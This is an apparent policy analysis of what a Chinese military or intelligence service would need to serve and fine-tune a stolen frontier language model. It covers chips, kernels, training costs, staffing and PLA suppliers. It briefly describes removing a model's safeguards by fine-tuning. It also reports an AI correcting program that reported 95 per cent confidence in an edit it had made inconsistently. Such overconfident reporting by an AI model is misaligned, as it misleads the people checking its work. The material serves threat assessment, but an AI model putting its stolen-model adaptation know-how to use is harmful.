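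*Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (Zuo, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a system from Huawei and the Chinese company SiliconFlow that runs R1 on a machine with 384 Ascend 910 chips. Each chip generated 1,943 tokens per second while every user received at least 20 per second. At that rate, eight chips would generate about 15,500 tokens per second, slightly more than DeepSeek got from a server of eight H800s at a similar speed per user. The system's answers were about as accurate as those from DeepSeek's own service on 16 tests. To achieve these results, the engineers wrote their own Ascend kernels and spread the model so widely that each half-chip held a single expert.

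| Work | Chips | People credited | Published | Tokens written per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMSYS, DeepSeek V3 | 96 Nvidia H100s | about 40 | two months after DeepSeek's own measurements | 22,300 per eight chips |
| Zuo and colleagues, DeepSeek R1 | Huawei machine with 384 Ascend 910s | 46 | five months after the model's release | 15,500 per eight chips |
| Huang, DeepSeek V4-Flash | four AMD MI250s | 1 | five months after the model's release | 1,300 in total |

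The last row is the most relevant to a small secret unit, because one author, Huang, got a modern model running on chips for which its makers had not designed it. Huang used a smaller model and never attempted a large service, so the output is not comparable with the other rows. The system produced 89 tokens per second for a single user and about 1,300 in total across 64 simultaneous requests. Much of the gain came from better communication between chips. At one stage, replacing the standard routine for exchanging results between them raised the speed from about 26 tokens per second to 60. Huang could build on SGLang and AMD's open libraries, and knew exactly what V4-Flash was supposed to calculate.

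### Ascend support on the first day

By 2026, the delay for Ascend had apparently vanished. When DeepSeek released V4 in April, Huawei announced within hours that its whole line of large Ascend machines could run it. Shan and colleagues judged that only Nvidia's and Huawei's software supported V4 properly on the first day, whereas only Nvidia's had done so for V3 and R1. Part of DeepSeek's own service ran on Huawei chips from the start. TrendForce, a market research firm, counted other Chinese chipmakers, including Cambricon, as also supporting V4 at launch, and noted that support for non-Nvidia chips had typically lagged by months.

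The work had begun long before release day. Chow and Chen, in *Huawei, DeepSeek strengthen China’s AI self-reliance with collaboration on V4 model*, reported that Huawei credited the result to close work with DeepSeek beforehand. A Reuters article in The Standard, *DeepSeek withholds latest AI model from US chipmakers including Nvidia sources say*, reported that Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers had a head start of several weeks. DeepSeek's part of the work seems to have taken longer. According to Bloomberg's *DeepSeek V4 delay shows shift to China chips, says CCTV account* (2026), a social media account linked to Chinese state television said the company had delayed V4 because it spent months reworking its software for Ascend. That account had an interest in promoting national self-reliance, but months of work would be consistent with what Huawei had needed for R1.

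The designers of a stolen American model would not have shaped it to suit Huawei's Ascend chips, as DeepSeek partly did with V4, or sent Huawei early copies. AMD's experience is probably a better guide to what would follow. On the first day, AMD's MI355X gave each V4-Pro user only one or two tokens per second, slower than most people read, and could not use the model's four-bit weights. Another AMD program could serve only one user at a time. AMD's engineers, working in the open on a documented model, then replaced the slow general-purpose code piece by piece and raised throughput more than a hundredfold by day 26.

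First-day support can also mean less than it seems to. Shan and colleagues based their detailed analysis of Ascend on Huawei's guide and a recording of V4-Flash running on 16 Ascend 950DTs, a chip that Huawei's published schedule listed as available only from the fourth quarter of 2026. DeepSeek warned that V4's capacity would be limited until Huawei shipped its new 950PR machines in quantity. Early software also leaves much of a chip's capacity unused, even on the best-supported hardware. PyTorch's *Serving DeepSeek V4 on GB300 with SGLang* reports that later tuning let Nvidia's GB300s produce five times as much output at the same speed per user.

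TrendForce's list of supported hardware included the two older Ascend generations, which more organisations are likely to own. Yu's account of using chips of this kind, published in July 2026, describes much more difficulty than the announcements suggest. Yu used Huawei's adapted version of vLLM to run V4-Flash as a judge of other models' answers, and also ran a second version of the model that could read images as well. The two jobs required twelve changes to the source code. Several faults appeared only because Yu combined features that the software's makers had not tested together. One silently corrupted the model's output when Yu split the model into two successive stages across the chips. Yu also switched off two features meant to raise throughput, because the image model did not work correctly with them.

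Both models worked, and the image model's test scores matched or exceeded those of a reference version. Yu is the only author, so this work too seems to have been within reach of a very small team, at least one starting with Huawei's software. But speed suffered and memory use rose. Yu's text model stored its weights at eight bits and took up about 300 gigabytes, roughly twice its size at four bits. Huawei lists four-bit formats among the additions in its 950 series. If older Ascends had to hold V4-Pro at eight bits, a copy would need 25 of them just for the weights, compared with the 14 calculated earlier. The MI250 also has no hardware for four-bit arithmetic. Huang avoided a similar problem there by keeping the weights at four bits and converting them during the calculation, which saves chips but takes skilled programming.

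The choice of chip therefore affects whether a service has to bring in outsiders. With enough H200s, it could start from mature public software and perhaps manage alone. Most of the people who know how to make a new model run fast on Ascends work at Huawei or at companies that depend on it. A service could ask them for help with an open-weight model of similar design without mentioning the stolen one. This would work better for general problems, such as chip faults under load, than for the stolen model's unusual features.

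### Can AI write the missing code?

Much of the work in a port is writing kernels, testing them and making them faster, and AI agents can now do all three. Ben Bajarin, head of the research firm Creative Strategies, told Reuters that AI coding tools had cut the time needed to make software run well on a given chip "from months to weeks".

Such help is clearly in demand in China. *CANN Bench* (Gao, Pan and Su, 2026), a paper with a contact author at Huawei, presents a set of tests for AI-written Ascend code and argues that people can no longer write kernels by hand fast enough. Each new family of models brings new ways of handling long texts and choosing experts, and somebody has to rework these for Ascend.

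Published success rates vary widely, and *AscendCraft* (2026) reported one of the best. Its system has a language model write each kernel in a simplified language, then translates that into Ascend code in several passes, with worked examples for each type of operation. Of 52 kernels, 98.1 per cent compiled and 90.4 per cent gave correct results. Claude Sonnet 4, asked to write Ascend code directly, had scored 13.0 per cent on the same tests. One likely reason for the gap is that the public code models learn from contains far more examples for Nvidia chips, and the intermediate language partly makes up for this.

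In *AKG kernel Agent* (2025), agents given four attempts at each kernel succeeded on 82 to 85 per cent of a mixed set for Ascend chips and 87 to 91 per cent for Nvidia chips. The gap of about five points suggests that Ascend is no longer much of an obstacle for a well-built agent. Success rates were lower, at 64 to 73 per cent, for matrix multiplication, which accounts for most of the arithmetic in a language model.

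Other results were much worse, even on Nvidia chips. In *KernelBenchX* (2026), the best of five methods got 30.7 per cent of its kernels right. Another method's code compiled 64.2 per cent of the time but was correct only 10.8 per cent of the time. The benchmarks contain different tasks and allow different numbers of attempts, which probably explains more of the gap between 30 and 90 per cent than the choice of chip does.

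These figures probably all understate what a state could do now. Claude Sonnet 4 dates from May 2025, and Anthropic has released several stronger generations since. The agents also had little time in the tests. *KernelGenBench* (2026), which covers six kinds of hardware, stopped each task after 30 minutes, whereas the agents that broke HAWK worked for 60 hours. The whole study used about 15 billion tokens and cost roughly $20,000, so a service could afford to repeat failed attempts many times.

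A success rate of 90 per cent would still leave about five of *AscendCraft*'s 52 kernels wrong, and one bad kernel can ruin everything a model writes. Finding a bad kernel is manageable if there is a correct version to compare it with, as there is in these tests. But the faults that took Huang and Yu so much effort were often in the connections between kernels, such as weights in the wrong order or numbers lost between two stages. An agent could help find those too, but it would need a reliable reference for the whole model. The developer's code would provide one, but a thief who had taken only the weights might not have a reference, and the agents could then produce fast kernels for the wrong calculation.

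A service could start this work without the stolen model by having an open-weight model such as V4, which already runs on Ascend, write and test the first kernels. Once one copy of the stolen model worked correctly, even if slowly, it could take over the work and speed up its own software.

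## Fine-tuning and further training

A stolen model that runs correctly still has only the training its developer gave it. That training did not include the thief's classified files, may have included little Chinese military jargon, and makes the model refuse some of the requests a military unit would make.

Published requests from Chinese units suggest what they want models to do. In *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, McFaul and Bresnick describe an August 2025 notice in which a PLA unit asked for a DeepSeek-based system to translate several languages, extract key information, answer questions, analyse flight paths and compare images. A unit in Anhui Province wanted a cyber training range that could use DeepSeek and other models for "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration". A general model can already do some of this, so a service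 would probably first test what the model could do without changing its weights.

### What instructions and documents achieve

The simplest way to adapt the model is to put instructions and a few worked examples in the prompt. For classified files, a service could use retrieval, in which a search program finds relevant passages and adds them to the analyst's question. The model can then draw on a report filed an hour earlier. The search program can also check which files each analyst may read, whereas a model trained on the files might repeat their contents to any user. The drawback is that longer prompts take more working memory and time.

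The Shenzhen Loop Area Institute's *SLAI T-Rex* (2026) reports results for both prompt examples and further training on the same task. The model had to turn a written planning problem, such as a nurses' rota or a delivery network, into a program that a mathematical solver could run. DeepSeek's V4-Flash averaged about 61 per cent over four tests, 76 per cent with five worked examples in the prompt, and 72 per cent after two stages of further training but without examples. The five examples therefore raised the average more than the training did, although the trained model might have done better still with examples.

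The model still made some errors when given examples. In one staffing problem, it allowed fractional numbers of workers, and it made the same mistake with five examples and in sixteen separate attempts. The institute's engineers concluded that correcting this kind of error required training, while many formatting and programming errors could be fixed without it.

A thief might also change the weights to stop the model from refusing requests. In November 2026 a joint report by the US House Homeland Security Committee and the House committee on China put the cost of removing an open-weight model's safeguards at a few thousand dollars in computing. Doing the same to a closed model would probably cost more, because the thief would first have to get training software working for it.

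### Four ways to change the weights

In ordinary fine-tuning, engineers train the model on pairs of requests and good answers. Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight, while adapter fine-tuning keeps the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of extra ones, called an adapter, to use with them. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a program or another model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Continued pretraining uses the model's original training method, predicting the next token in a large body of text, but with new text on the subject of interest.

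The table gives rough requirements for a model of V4-Pro's size. The memory column excludes working memory, and the arithmetic column assumes the chips run at 30 per cent of their top speed.

| Method | H200s for memory | H200-hours | Data | Hardest part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adapter fine-tuning | 12 to 29 | about 6 | thousands of checked examples | writing good examples |
| Full fine-tuning | 182 | about 6 | thousands of checked examples | dividing the model among many chips |
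| Reinforcement learning with an adapter | 12 to 29, plus a copy to write answers | hundreds | tasks with a reliable way of scoring answers | keeping two programs in agreement |
| Continued pretraining | 182 | about 14,000 | tens of billions of tokens of text | adding knowledge without damaging old skills |

Full fine-tuning takes so much memory because the chips have to keep about 16 bytes for each weight. The weight itself takes two bytes, and so does its gradient, the number that tells the program which way to adjust it. The usual training method, AdamW, also keeps a more precise copy of the weight and two running averages of past gradients, at four bytes each. For V4-Pro, that comes to

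> 1.6 trillion weights × 16 bytes = 25.6 terabytes

or at least 182 H200s, which means 23 servers. A model with five trillion weights would need 568 chips.

A talk by Jiang (2026), a doctoral researcher at Aalto University and Mind Lab, suggests that the rule is about right. *Optimizing Reinforcement Learning at Trillion-Parameter Scale* puts the minimum for full reinforcement learning on Kimi K2, which has 1.04 trillion weights, at 288 Nvidia A100s, with 256 for training and 32 for generating answers. These A100s have 80 gigabytes of memory each, so the rule gives 208 of them for training, before counting working memory.

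Engineers can get below the minimum number of chips by moving some of the numbers to the servers' ordinary memory. The chips need the precise copy and the two averages only when they update the weights, and these account for 12 of the 16 bytes. With these moved off the chips, V4-Pro would fit on 46 H200s. *SLAI T-Rex* describes a version of this method that fetches the next batch of numbers while the chips are still updating the last one, so little time is lost. The method requires fewer chips, but engineers have to write and test the code that moves the numbers.

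An adapter avoids most of the problem. A block of weights with 7,168 rows and 7,168 columns, matching V4-Pro's layer width, holds about 51 million numbers. Engineers leave these unchanged and add the product of two thin blocks, one with 7,168 rows and 32 columns and the other with 32 rows and 7,168 columns. The thin blocks together hold only about 459,000 numbers, and only these need gradients and averages. The 32 is called the adapter's rank, and engineers can choose a smaller rank to save memory.

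The share of trainable numbers is larger for the narrower blocks inside the experts. Jiang gives about 32 billion trainable numbers for a rank of 32 on Kimi K2, or 3 per cent of the model. The same share of V4-Pro would need about 0.8 terabytes at 16 bytes each. Together with the 865-gigabyte download, that would take 12 H200s, or 29 if the training software can handle the frozen weights only at 16 bits. With a rank of 8 and the smaller download, everything would just fit on a single server, with almost no space left for working memory.

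The arithmetic is small by comparison. A standard estimate for the number of operations is

> 6 × active weights × tokens

Training takes about six operations per active weight for each token. Reading the token takes two, a multiplication and an addition, and computing the gradients takes about four more. Training a model with 50 billion active weights on a billion tokens therefore takes about 3 × 10^20 operations. An H200 can do at most about 990 trillion operations a second at 16 bits. At 30 per cent of that speed, one chip would need about a million seconds, or 280 hours.

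The 182 chips that can hold the full training data would process a billion tokens in about an hour and a half. A set of 10,000 examples with 2,000 tokens each comes to only 20 million tokens, which the same chips could process in two minutes. A single eight-chip server could do the arithmetic for a billion tokens in a day and a half, but it has less than a twentieth of the memory required. Memory would therefore limit a service with only a few servers much more than computing time would.

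Continued pretraining is the exception because it can use far more text. *Train Separately, Merge Together* (2026) used 50 billion tokens for one stage of training a model with only seven billion weights. That stage ran on 64 H100s, while fine-tuning and reinforcement learning used 16 each. Training V4-Pro on the same amount of text would take about 14,000 H200-hours, or a little over three days on 182 chips. An agency with 182 H200s could easily spare them for three days, but it might have trouble finding 50 billion tokens of useful text on missiles or naval signals.

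### Published runs on trillion-weight models

Since late 2025, several groups have used reinforcement learning to train adapters for models with a trillion weights or more. KrASIA's *Mind Lab puts continual learning to the test with Macaron-V1* describes a run on Kimi K2 in December 2025. According to xyzlabs's *Orbit Claims Single-Node RL Post-Training for Trillion-Parameter AI Models*, SphereLab, a research group at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, then wrote a program called Orbit to do this training on one server. The largest of these models is Kimi K3, which is covered in LMSYS's *SGLang and Miles Add Day-0 Support for Kimi K3* (2026).

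| Source | Model | Chips | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| KrASIA | Kimi K2 (1 trillion) | 64 Nvidia H800s | close to full training with about 10% of the resources |
| xyzlabs | Kimi K2.6 (1 trillion) | 8 Nvidia B200s | scores rose over about 200 training steps |
| xyzlabs | DeepSeek V4-Pro (1.6 trillion) | 8 Nvidia B200s | ran stably, with no real gain in scores |
| LMSYS | Kimi K3 (2.8 trillion) | 64 Nvidia GB300s | from 13 to 23 of 30 competition problems in 12 hours |

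The Kimi K3 result probably overstates how much mathematics the model learned. The test cut answers off at 4,096 tokens and counted unfinished solutions as wrong, so part of the gain may have come from writing shorter answers. Shorter answers would still be useful to a service with few chips.

Training arithmetic accounted for little of the chip time in the same run. The run had 60 steps with 64 answers each, so the model learned from fewer than 4,000 answers, or at most about 16 million tokens. By the formula above, training a model with 50 billion active weights on that many tokens would take about five H200-hours, but the run took 768 chip-hours on newer chips. Much of the rest presumably went on writing the answers and switching between two programs. The program that wrote answers used up to 225 gigabytes per chip, and the one that trained the adapter started at about 155. Together they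 needed more than the chip's 277 gigabytes, so each had to clear most of its data from the chip's memory while the other worked.

The Orbit run on V4-Pro mainly tested whether the system would fit and stay stable. The model was already good at the problems SphereLab gave it, so there was little to gain. A service training a stolen frontier model would also need problems hard enough to improve it.

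Training on longer tasks takes more hardware. Prime Intellect's *RL at 1T Scale* describes training GLM-5, a Chinese open-weight model with 744 billion weights, on programming tasks of up to 131,000 tokens. The training used 28 servers of H200s, which would normally mean 224 chips, and each step took less than five minutes. A cyber unit training a model to break into networks would probably need hardware closer to this than to Orbit's single server, because the model would have to practise on long tasks.

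### Skill and data

Reinforcement learning on a mixture-of-experts model is hard to get right because one program generates the answers and another trains the model on them, and the two do the same arithmetic slightly differently. Jiang gives an example in which the first program scores one expert at 0.501 and another at 0.499 for a token, while the second scores them at 0.498 and 0.502. The second program therefore sends the token to a different expert, and training adjusts weights that weren't used to generate the answer.

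The remedy is to record which experts the first program chose and make the second use the same ones. The serving program, vLLM, makes extra copies of busy experts and renumbers them. It initially recorded the new numbers, so training used the wrong experts until engineers fixed the error. Orbit reduces the mismatch by using the same compressed weights for both jobs.

Patronus AI's *Getting GLM-5.2 NVFP4 Post-Training Off the Ground* describes similar trouble. Its engineers wanted to train an adapter until the model could finish a level of *Super Mario Bros.*, but first they had to solve problems with memory, loading the model across several machines, and unstable training. LMSYS built several checks into its own system before working on the training recipe. One check has both programs score the same fixed answer after every step, to confirm that the trained adapter reaches the program that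 writes answers. Without such checks, a team could spend days training an adapter that had no effect.

All these engineers worked with published models, and Moonshot, Kimi's developer, helped LMSYS with K3. As with serving software, a service could hire a company to build a training system for V4, then move the system to its own building and adapt it to the stolen model. An adapter trained on V4 would not work on the stolen model, because its blocks have to match the shape of the model they were trained for. A contractor would need access to the stolen weights to train the final adapter.

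Data can be harder to hand over than software. *SLAI T-Rex* used about 10,000 examples for fine-tuning, many of them written by the model. Another AI program corrected errors, a second reviewed the corrections, and the engineers then ran the resulting code as a final test. The reviewing program rejected 826 of the 10,000 samples, and the final test removed 293 more. In one case, the correcting program changed a delivery cost from 2 to 3 in the description but not in the code, and reported 95 per cent confidence in the result.

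Training on 10,000 examples improved V4-Flash on some tests and made it worse on others, and increasing the set to 50,000 did not reverse the losses. The engineers instead improved the existing examples, trained in two stages and mixed in 10 to 15 per cent general material so that the model would keep its other skills.

Planning problems suit this kind of training because a solver can check the answers automatically. A cyber unit can also check results easily, since an attack on a test network either works or fails. Judging an intelligence assessment or a translation of a coded conversation takes experienced people, who also need security clearances if the material is classified. An outside company could supply the training software, but the service's own analysts would probably have to write or check the examples.

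### Training on Ascend chips

After DeepSeek's R1 model appeared in January 2025, Chinese officials encouraged the company to use Huawei's Ascend chips for the successor, R2. The Decoder's *Deepseek reportedly delayed its latest AI model after technical issues*, which relays a *Financial Times* report, says that DeepSeek could not complete a successful training run on the chips, even with Huawei engineers on site. insideHPC's *DeepSeek Model Delay Forces Use of NVIDIA GPUs* (2025), which quotes the same newspaper's sources, says that the company went back to Nvidia chips for training and kept Huawei's for inference.

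DeepSeek was attempting a much larger job than a thief would need to do. Training a new model means processing trillions of tokens over weeks or months. Chips that fail occasionally can ruin such a run but do little harm to a fine-tuning job that lasts an afternoon. The episode is still a warning, because few organisations in China have better engineers than DeepSeek or could expect as much help from Huawei.

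By June 2026, Huawei's Ascend chips could handle full fine-tuning of a very large model. *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China's AI self-reliance* (Feng, 2026) reported that a team had trained all the weights of DeepSeek's V4-Pro on at least 1,000 Ascend 910C chips. The team included people from Huawei, the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute, a data research institute and Harbin Institute of Technology's Shenzhen campus. *华为昇腾910C芯片成功完成1.6万亿DeepSeek全参数后训练* (DoNews) adds that they worked with a Shenzhen AI computing platform. Five organisations therefore took part in a job that an intelligence service with a stolen model would want to keep in-house.

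*SLAI T-Rex*, the institute's own account, explains why the work needed so many specialists. With the published training recipe, the chips did useful arithmetic at only 11.67 per cent of their top speed, and exchanging data between chips took just over half of the processing time. The engineers changed how they divided the model, combined many small operations and had an AI agent rewrite some of the kernels. These changes raised the rate of useful arithmetic to 34.22 per cent of top speed. In the H200 example, the same improvement would cut the chip-hours needed to train on a billion tokens from about 720 to about 245.

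The slowest kernel, which took 17 per cent of the computing time, calculates the gradients for V4's method of handling long texts. Serving software does not include this kernel, so a service that had managed to run a stolen model on Ascends would still have to write a second set of kernels before it could train all the weights. The training raised V4-Pro's average on the planning tests modestly, from 70 to 77 per cent.

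Smaller projects have also moved their training to Ascend. *Intern Lumina U2* (2026) describes a model that interprets and generates images. Its makers trained, tested and served it entirely on these chips. A standard Huawei tool redirected most calls meant for Nvidia hardware, so the engineers did not have to rewrite that code. But they had to rebuild the expert layers and part of the image decoder, because the original code for these relied on software that does not exist for Ascend.

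Training a leading model from scratch on Chinese chips has taken longer. In June, Shen wrote in *Can Chinese silicon replace Nvidia?* (2026) that none of China's top models was known to have done its main training on them, although McFaul and Bresnick mention reports that Zhipu, a Beijing developer, uses Huawei's chips for training. In November, TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) cited a Chinese newspaper's claim that DeepSeek would try again. Li's *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027* (2026) names the newer Ascend 950 as the main training chip.

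The software for Huawei's Ascend chips is improving quickly. On 30 September 2026, DeepSeek released Ascend versions of several of its libraries, and in December it added the code it uses to serve V4.1 Flash on those chips (TechNode, *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips*, 2026). Shan and Patel (2026), in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, call Huawei's software "already mature and well developed", but argue that neither company could have done this work alone. Huawei has no leading AI laboratory to prove its chips on, and DeepSeek cannot buy all the computing power it needs.

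An adapter would be the more realistic choice for a service that has only Ascends. *SLAI T-Rex* gives 64 gigabytes of memory for each Ascend processor, so full fine-tuning of V4-Pro would need at least 400 processors if everything stayed in fast memory. An adapter of rank 32 would need about 38 with the original weights frozen at eight bits. But the runs in the table above all used Nvidia chips, so the service would also have to get the adapter software working on Ascend.

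## How many engineers are needed and who employs them

The number of engineers a service needs depends on what it wants to do with a stolen model and which chips it has. Huang and Yu each worked alone to get the smaller V4 model running on chips that were hard to use, while people from five organisations together trained all of V4-Pro's weights on Ascend chips. Even the largest team would be small for a national intelligence service, so the harder problem is finding the right people.

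### Five kinds of work

Accelerator programmers write and repair kernels, and matter most when the chips are Ascends or when the stolen model uses operations that public software lacks. Serving engineers divide the model among chips, schedule requests and find faults in the connections between programs. Operators replace broken parts, restart crashed machines and maintain the power, cooling and network. Fine-tuning specialists build the training system and choose its settings. Evaluators check whether the model's answers are right. This requires people who can write tests and, for subjects like missile guidance, people who know the subject.

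Published projects give only a rough idea of team sizes, because the number of people credited is a poor measure of labour. Huang and Yu both built on code that many other engineers had written. Some of the 40 or so people credited with LMSYS's DeepSeek system, or the 46 credited with the system on Huawei's 384-chip machine, may have spent only a few weeks on the work. All of these projects also started from a documented model. The table therefore gives estimates, with lower figures for H200s and a model that resembles published ones, and higher figures for Ascends or an unfamiliar design.

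| Role | One copy for a small team | Large service running day and night | Training an adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerator programming | 1–3 | 5–12 | 1–3 |
| Distributed serving | 1–2 | 5–10 | 1–2 |
| Data-centre operation | 1–2 | 10–15 | 1–2 |
| Fine-tuning | 0 | 0 | 2–4 |
| Evaluation | 1–2 | 3–5 | 4–10 |
| Total | 4–9 | 23–42 | 9–21 |

The large service in the middle column has several hundred accelerators, about what 500 continuous agents need on H200s. Operators are its largest group of staff. A week has 168 hours, so keeping one operator on duty at all times takes about five people, allowing for leave and illness, and keeping two on duty takes about ten. A small team running one copy doesn't need round-the-clock staffing because it can leave a crashed server until morning.

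Most of the evaluators in the last column would be analysts the service already employs, because they would have to write and check the training examples. The same programmers and operators could work on all three jobs, so a body doing all three would need about 30 to 55 people in total.

### Scarce skills and skills for sale

The closest job category to the first two rows of the table is the high-performance computing engineer, who makes programs run fast on many processors at once. China Daily's *Spring recruitment season highlights surging demand for talent in AI roles* (2026) cites figures from Maimai, a Chinese recruitment platform, showing one qualified candidate for every seven such vacancies at the end of February 2026. AI jobs had risen in a year from 2 to 26 per cent of the technology posts Maimai counted. Some of that rise may come from employers adding "AI" to the titles of existing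 jobs, but relabelling is less likely to explain the shortage of computing engineers. Only some of these engineers will have worked on language models, and fewer still on Ascends.

Pay reflects the shortage. According to VnExpress' *China struggles to fill AI jobs as tech boom intensifies recruitment*, new AI PhD graduates can earn up to a million yuan (about $138,000) a year, and the most sought-after people can earn 10 to 20 million yuan. DeepSeek pays its deep-learning researchers up to 1.54 million yuan.

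Operators are much easier to find, since companies that sell servers commonly install and maintain them too. Engineers who can train adapters fall somewhere in between. A good engineer could copy one of the working systems that several groups have published, but it takes experience to notice when a training run has gone wrong without obvious signs.

A service would also care how much each person has to know. A technician can replace a failed chip without knowing which model runs on it. A kernel programmer can test code on blocks of random numbers with the right dimensions, although an expert might recognise that the dimensions match no published model. Whoever tracks down silent errors in the finished system needs the real weights, so this is the worst job to give to an outsider. It is also one of the hardest to fill from inside, because it requires some of the scarcest skills in the table.

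### What the PLA buys

The best evidence on the PLA's suppliers comes from contract awards. Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) collected 2,857 AI-related award notices that the PLA published between January 2023 and December 2024 (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025, *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*). They found 1,560 organisations that had won at least one contract and looked more closely at the 338 that had won two or more.

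| Supplier type | Repeat winners | Contracts won | Total published value | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private firms | 243 | 764 | $100.8 million | $170,000 |
| Universities and research institutes | 55 | 423 | $43.4 million | $161,000 |
| State-owned companies | 40 | about 410 | $242.9 million | $747,000 |

The number of contracts for state-owned companies is calculated from the contracts' average value and the share of notices without a price. "Private" here means only that a firm does not describe itself as state-owned, and many such firms probably have less visible ties to the state.

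Private firms won nearly half of the repeat winners' contracts, but state-owned companies took 63 per cent of the published contract value. *The Private Firms Powering China's Military AI Push* (Sun, 2026), an article in *The Diplomat*, argues from the same data that private firms deliver most of the work. That is true of the number of contracts but not of their value. Eleven of the fifteen most successful suppliers were state-owned companies or research institutions with defence ties. The Chinese Academy of Sciences and its affiliates won 92 contracts, and the state-owned electronics conglomerate CETC won 90.

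CSET's earlier study, *Harnessed Lightning*, looked at 273 suppliers of AI equipment to the PLA and had already found that most were private technology companies founded after 2010. But which organization ranks first can depend on the search method. Datenna's *Artificial Intelligence and the People's Liberation Army* (2025) sorted PLA tenders since 2020 by the Chinese words for "smart" and "intelligence", and found that Xi'an Jiaotong University had won 82 of 114 bids for "intelligent combat" systems.

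Most of these contracts are too small to pay for the scarcest people. If an engineer with a doctorate earns a million yuan a year, the average contract won by a private firm would pay for one such engineer for about 15 months, even if the firm spent nothing on hardware. It would not pay one of DeepSeek's best-paid researchers for a year. The average contract won by a state-owned firm would pay for five engineers at a million yuan each for a year, roughly the smallest team in the table. Some contracts are much larger, such as the $5.1 million one that a CETC institute in Nanjing won for a system to combine and use large amounts of data, which would pay for 37 such engineers for a year.

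The averages are only a rough guide to language-model work, because McFaul and colleagues also counted drones, robots, virtual-reality training and logistics systems. Their dataset contains no classified contracts and is incomplete for the first four months of 2023. A contract to run a stolen model would be secret. The published awards are still useful evidence of which companies the PLA already knows and what sort of work it trusts them with.

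### Shanxi 100 Trust and the installers

DeepSeek contracts come closer to the work in question. *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* (Cheung and Lau, 2025), written for the Jamestown Foundation, an American research organisation, identifies dozens of PLA procurement documents for tools built on DeepSeek's models, all from the preceding six months. Private companies had won most of the contracts. Cheung and Lau suggest that private firms react faster to new technology than state-owned ones. Dozens is a small number for a platform that posts about 25,000 notices a day. Sun describes the same analysis as covering "hundreds" of tenders, which seems to be a mistake.

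Cheung and Lau's main example is Shanxi 100 Trust Information Technology, a company from a coal-mining region in northern China that has won one of the largest of these contracts. It has clearance for classified projects and builds its computing systems mainly on Huawei's Kunpeng processors and Ascend chips. Its defence contracts are worth tens of millions of yuan, but Cheung and Lau describe them as "all for AI hardware". Through these contracts, the company has shown that it can supply machines and presumably install DeepSeek on them, but not that it can write kernels or repair a serving program.

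Sun puts 100 Trust's staff at 266 and reports that on 8 February 2026 the Cyberspace Force's procurement department published a notice that the company had submitted false materials in a bid. The company, its legal representative and its bidding agent were banned from all military procurement for one year. The Cyberspace Force is the most likely thief in the armed forces, and until February 2027 it can't openly buy from 100 Trust, one of the few private suppliers with both Ascend experience and clearance for secret work.

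Sun takes the case as a sign that firms exaggerate their abilities because the PLA wants more than honest suppliers can deliver. That is plausible, though firms can also submit false bid papers about their finances or past contracts. Recorded Future (2025), an American threat-intelligence company, similarly warns that firms selling AI tools for intelligence work probably have an incentive to overstate how well the tools perform. The notice also suggests that the Cyberspace Force checks at least some of what bidders tell it.

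A contractor running a stolen, undocumented model would lack most of the help available for a published one. To install V4 on Ascends, for example, a contractor can download the weights, use Huawei's adapted serving software, copy the recommended settings and compare the results with published scores. If the model fails, the contractor can search public bug reports or call Huawei.

Sun's explanation for the private firms' success supports the same conclusion. Because DeepSeek's models are free, firms compete on how fast they can customise one and deliver a working system. This favours people who can connect a model to a client's databases and build a usable interface for officers, skills that a service would want after it had the stolen model running. A company like 100 Trust could also fill much of the operators' row in the table. A firm with 266 employees might have a few strong kernel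 programmers, but published Ascend code or a contract to port a model that Huawei did not yet support would be better evidence of that skill.

Some suppliers look more capable. iFlytek Digital was the only private firm in McFaul and colleagues' data with at least 20 contracts, including one for a speech-processing and translation system. It was a subsidiary of the speech and language company iFlytek until 2021, and its ultimate owners afterwards included iFlytek executives, so it could probably find people who develop models as well as people who install them. Harbin Institute of Technology, one of seven universities with especially close ties to the defence industry, also won AI contracts. Its Shenzhen campus helped train V4-Pro on Ascend chips, so at least one established military supplier has staff who have worked directly on a model that size.

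### Recruiting engineers into the services

The PLA can hire specialists without making them soldiers. According to War on the Rocks, an American defence publication, these "contract civilians" sign individual contracts for several years, and the Central Military Commission widened their recruitment in 2017. Recruitment is slow. According to the Commission's Political Work Department's announcement of the 2026 intake, *2026年军队文职人员公开招考公告*, applicants registered in early November 2025 and took a written examination on 14 December, with results due around the end of January. An interview, a medical examination and political vetting followed, and units could begin approving appointments in May 2026. New staff then normally serve six months on probation.

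People with doctorates, and some master's graduates in science, engineering and medicine from leading universities, can skip the written examination if a senior political department approves. They still go through political vetting, which covers religion, foreign travel, social contacts and the political background of close relatives. Vetting could delay or exclude some of the many good machine-learning engineers who have studied or worked abroad. The PLA also recruits people with doctorates directly as officers, but the National University of Defense Technology's recruitment plan, *国防科技大学2026-2027年度直接选拔招录军官计划* (2026), lists computer-science research posts with one vacancy each.

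The recruitment notice gives no salaries, so the pay cannot be compared precisely with DeepSeek's. Pay was already a known problem before the current AI boom. Defense One (2023) reported that competition from private employers, especially in high technology, was making it harder for the PLA to keep its people. An engineer who can choose among seven vacancies has little reason to wait half a year for one in the military, unless drawn by patriotism, job security or the work itself. A stolen frontier model might strongly attract the right person, but the recruiters could not advertise it.

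There is little direct evidence that the PLA lacks machine-learning engineers. Bresnick, in *China Bets Big on Military AI*, says only that it is unclear whether the Chinese military has the skilled workforce to create world-class AI systems. *AI and the PLA’s New Revolution in Military Affairs*, from NBR, an American research organisation on Asia, lists a lack of talent and reliable data among the obstacles to AI-assisted command. The Star's *Can PLA training catch up with China’s rapid weapon development?* (2026) covers a May 2026 warning in the military newspaper PLA Daily that some units had put too little effort into developing specialists. The warning mainly concerned soldiers who could not operate new weapons properly, and it did not name the units or give the scale of the problem.

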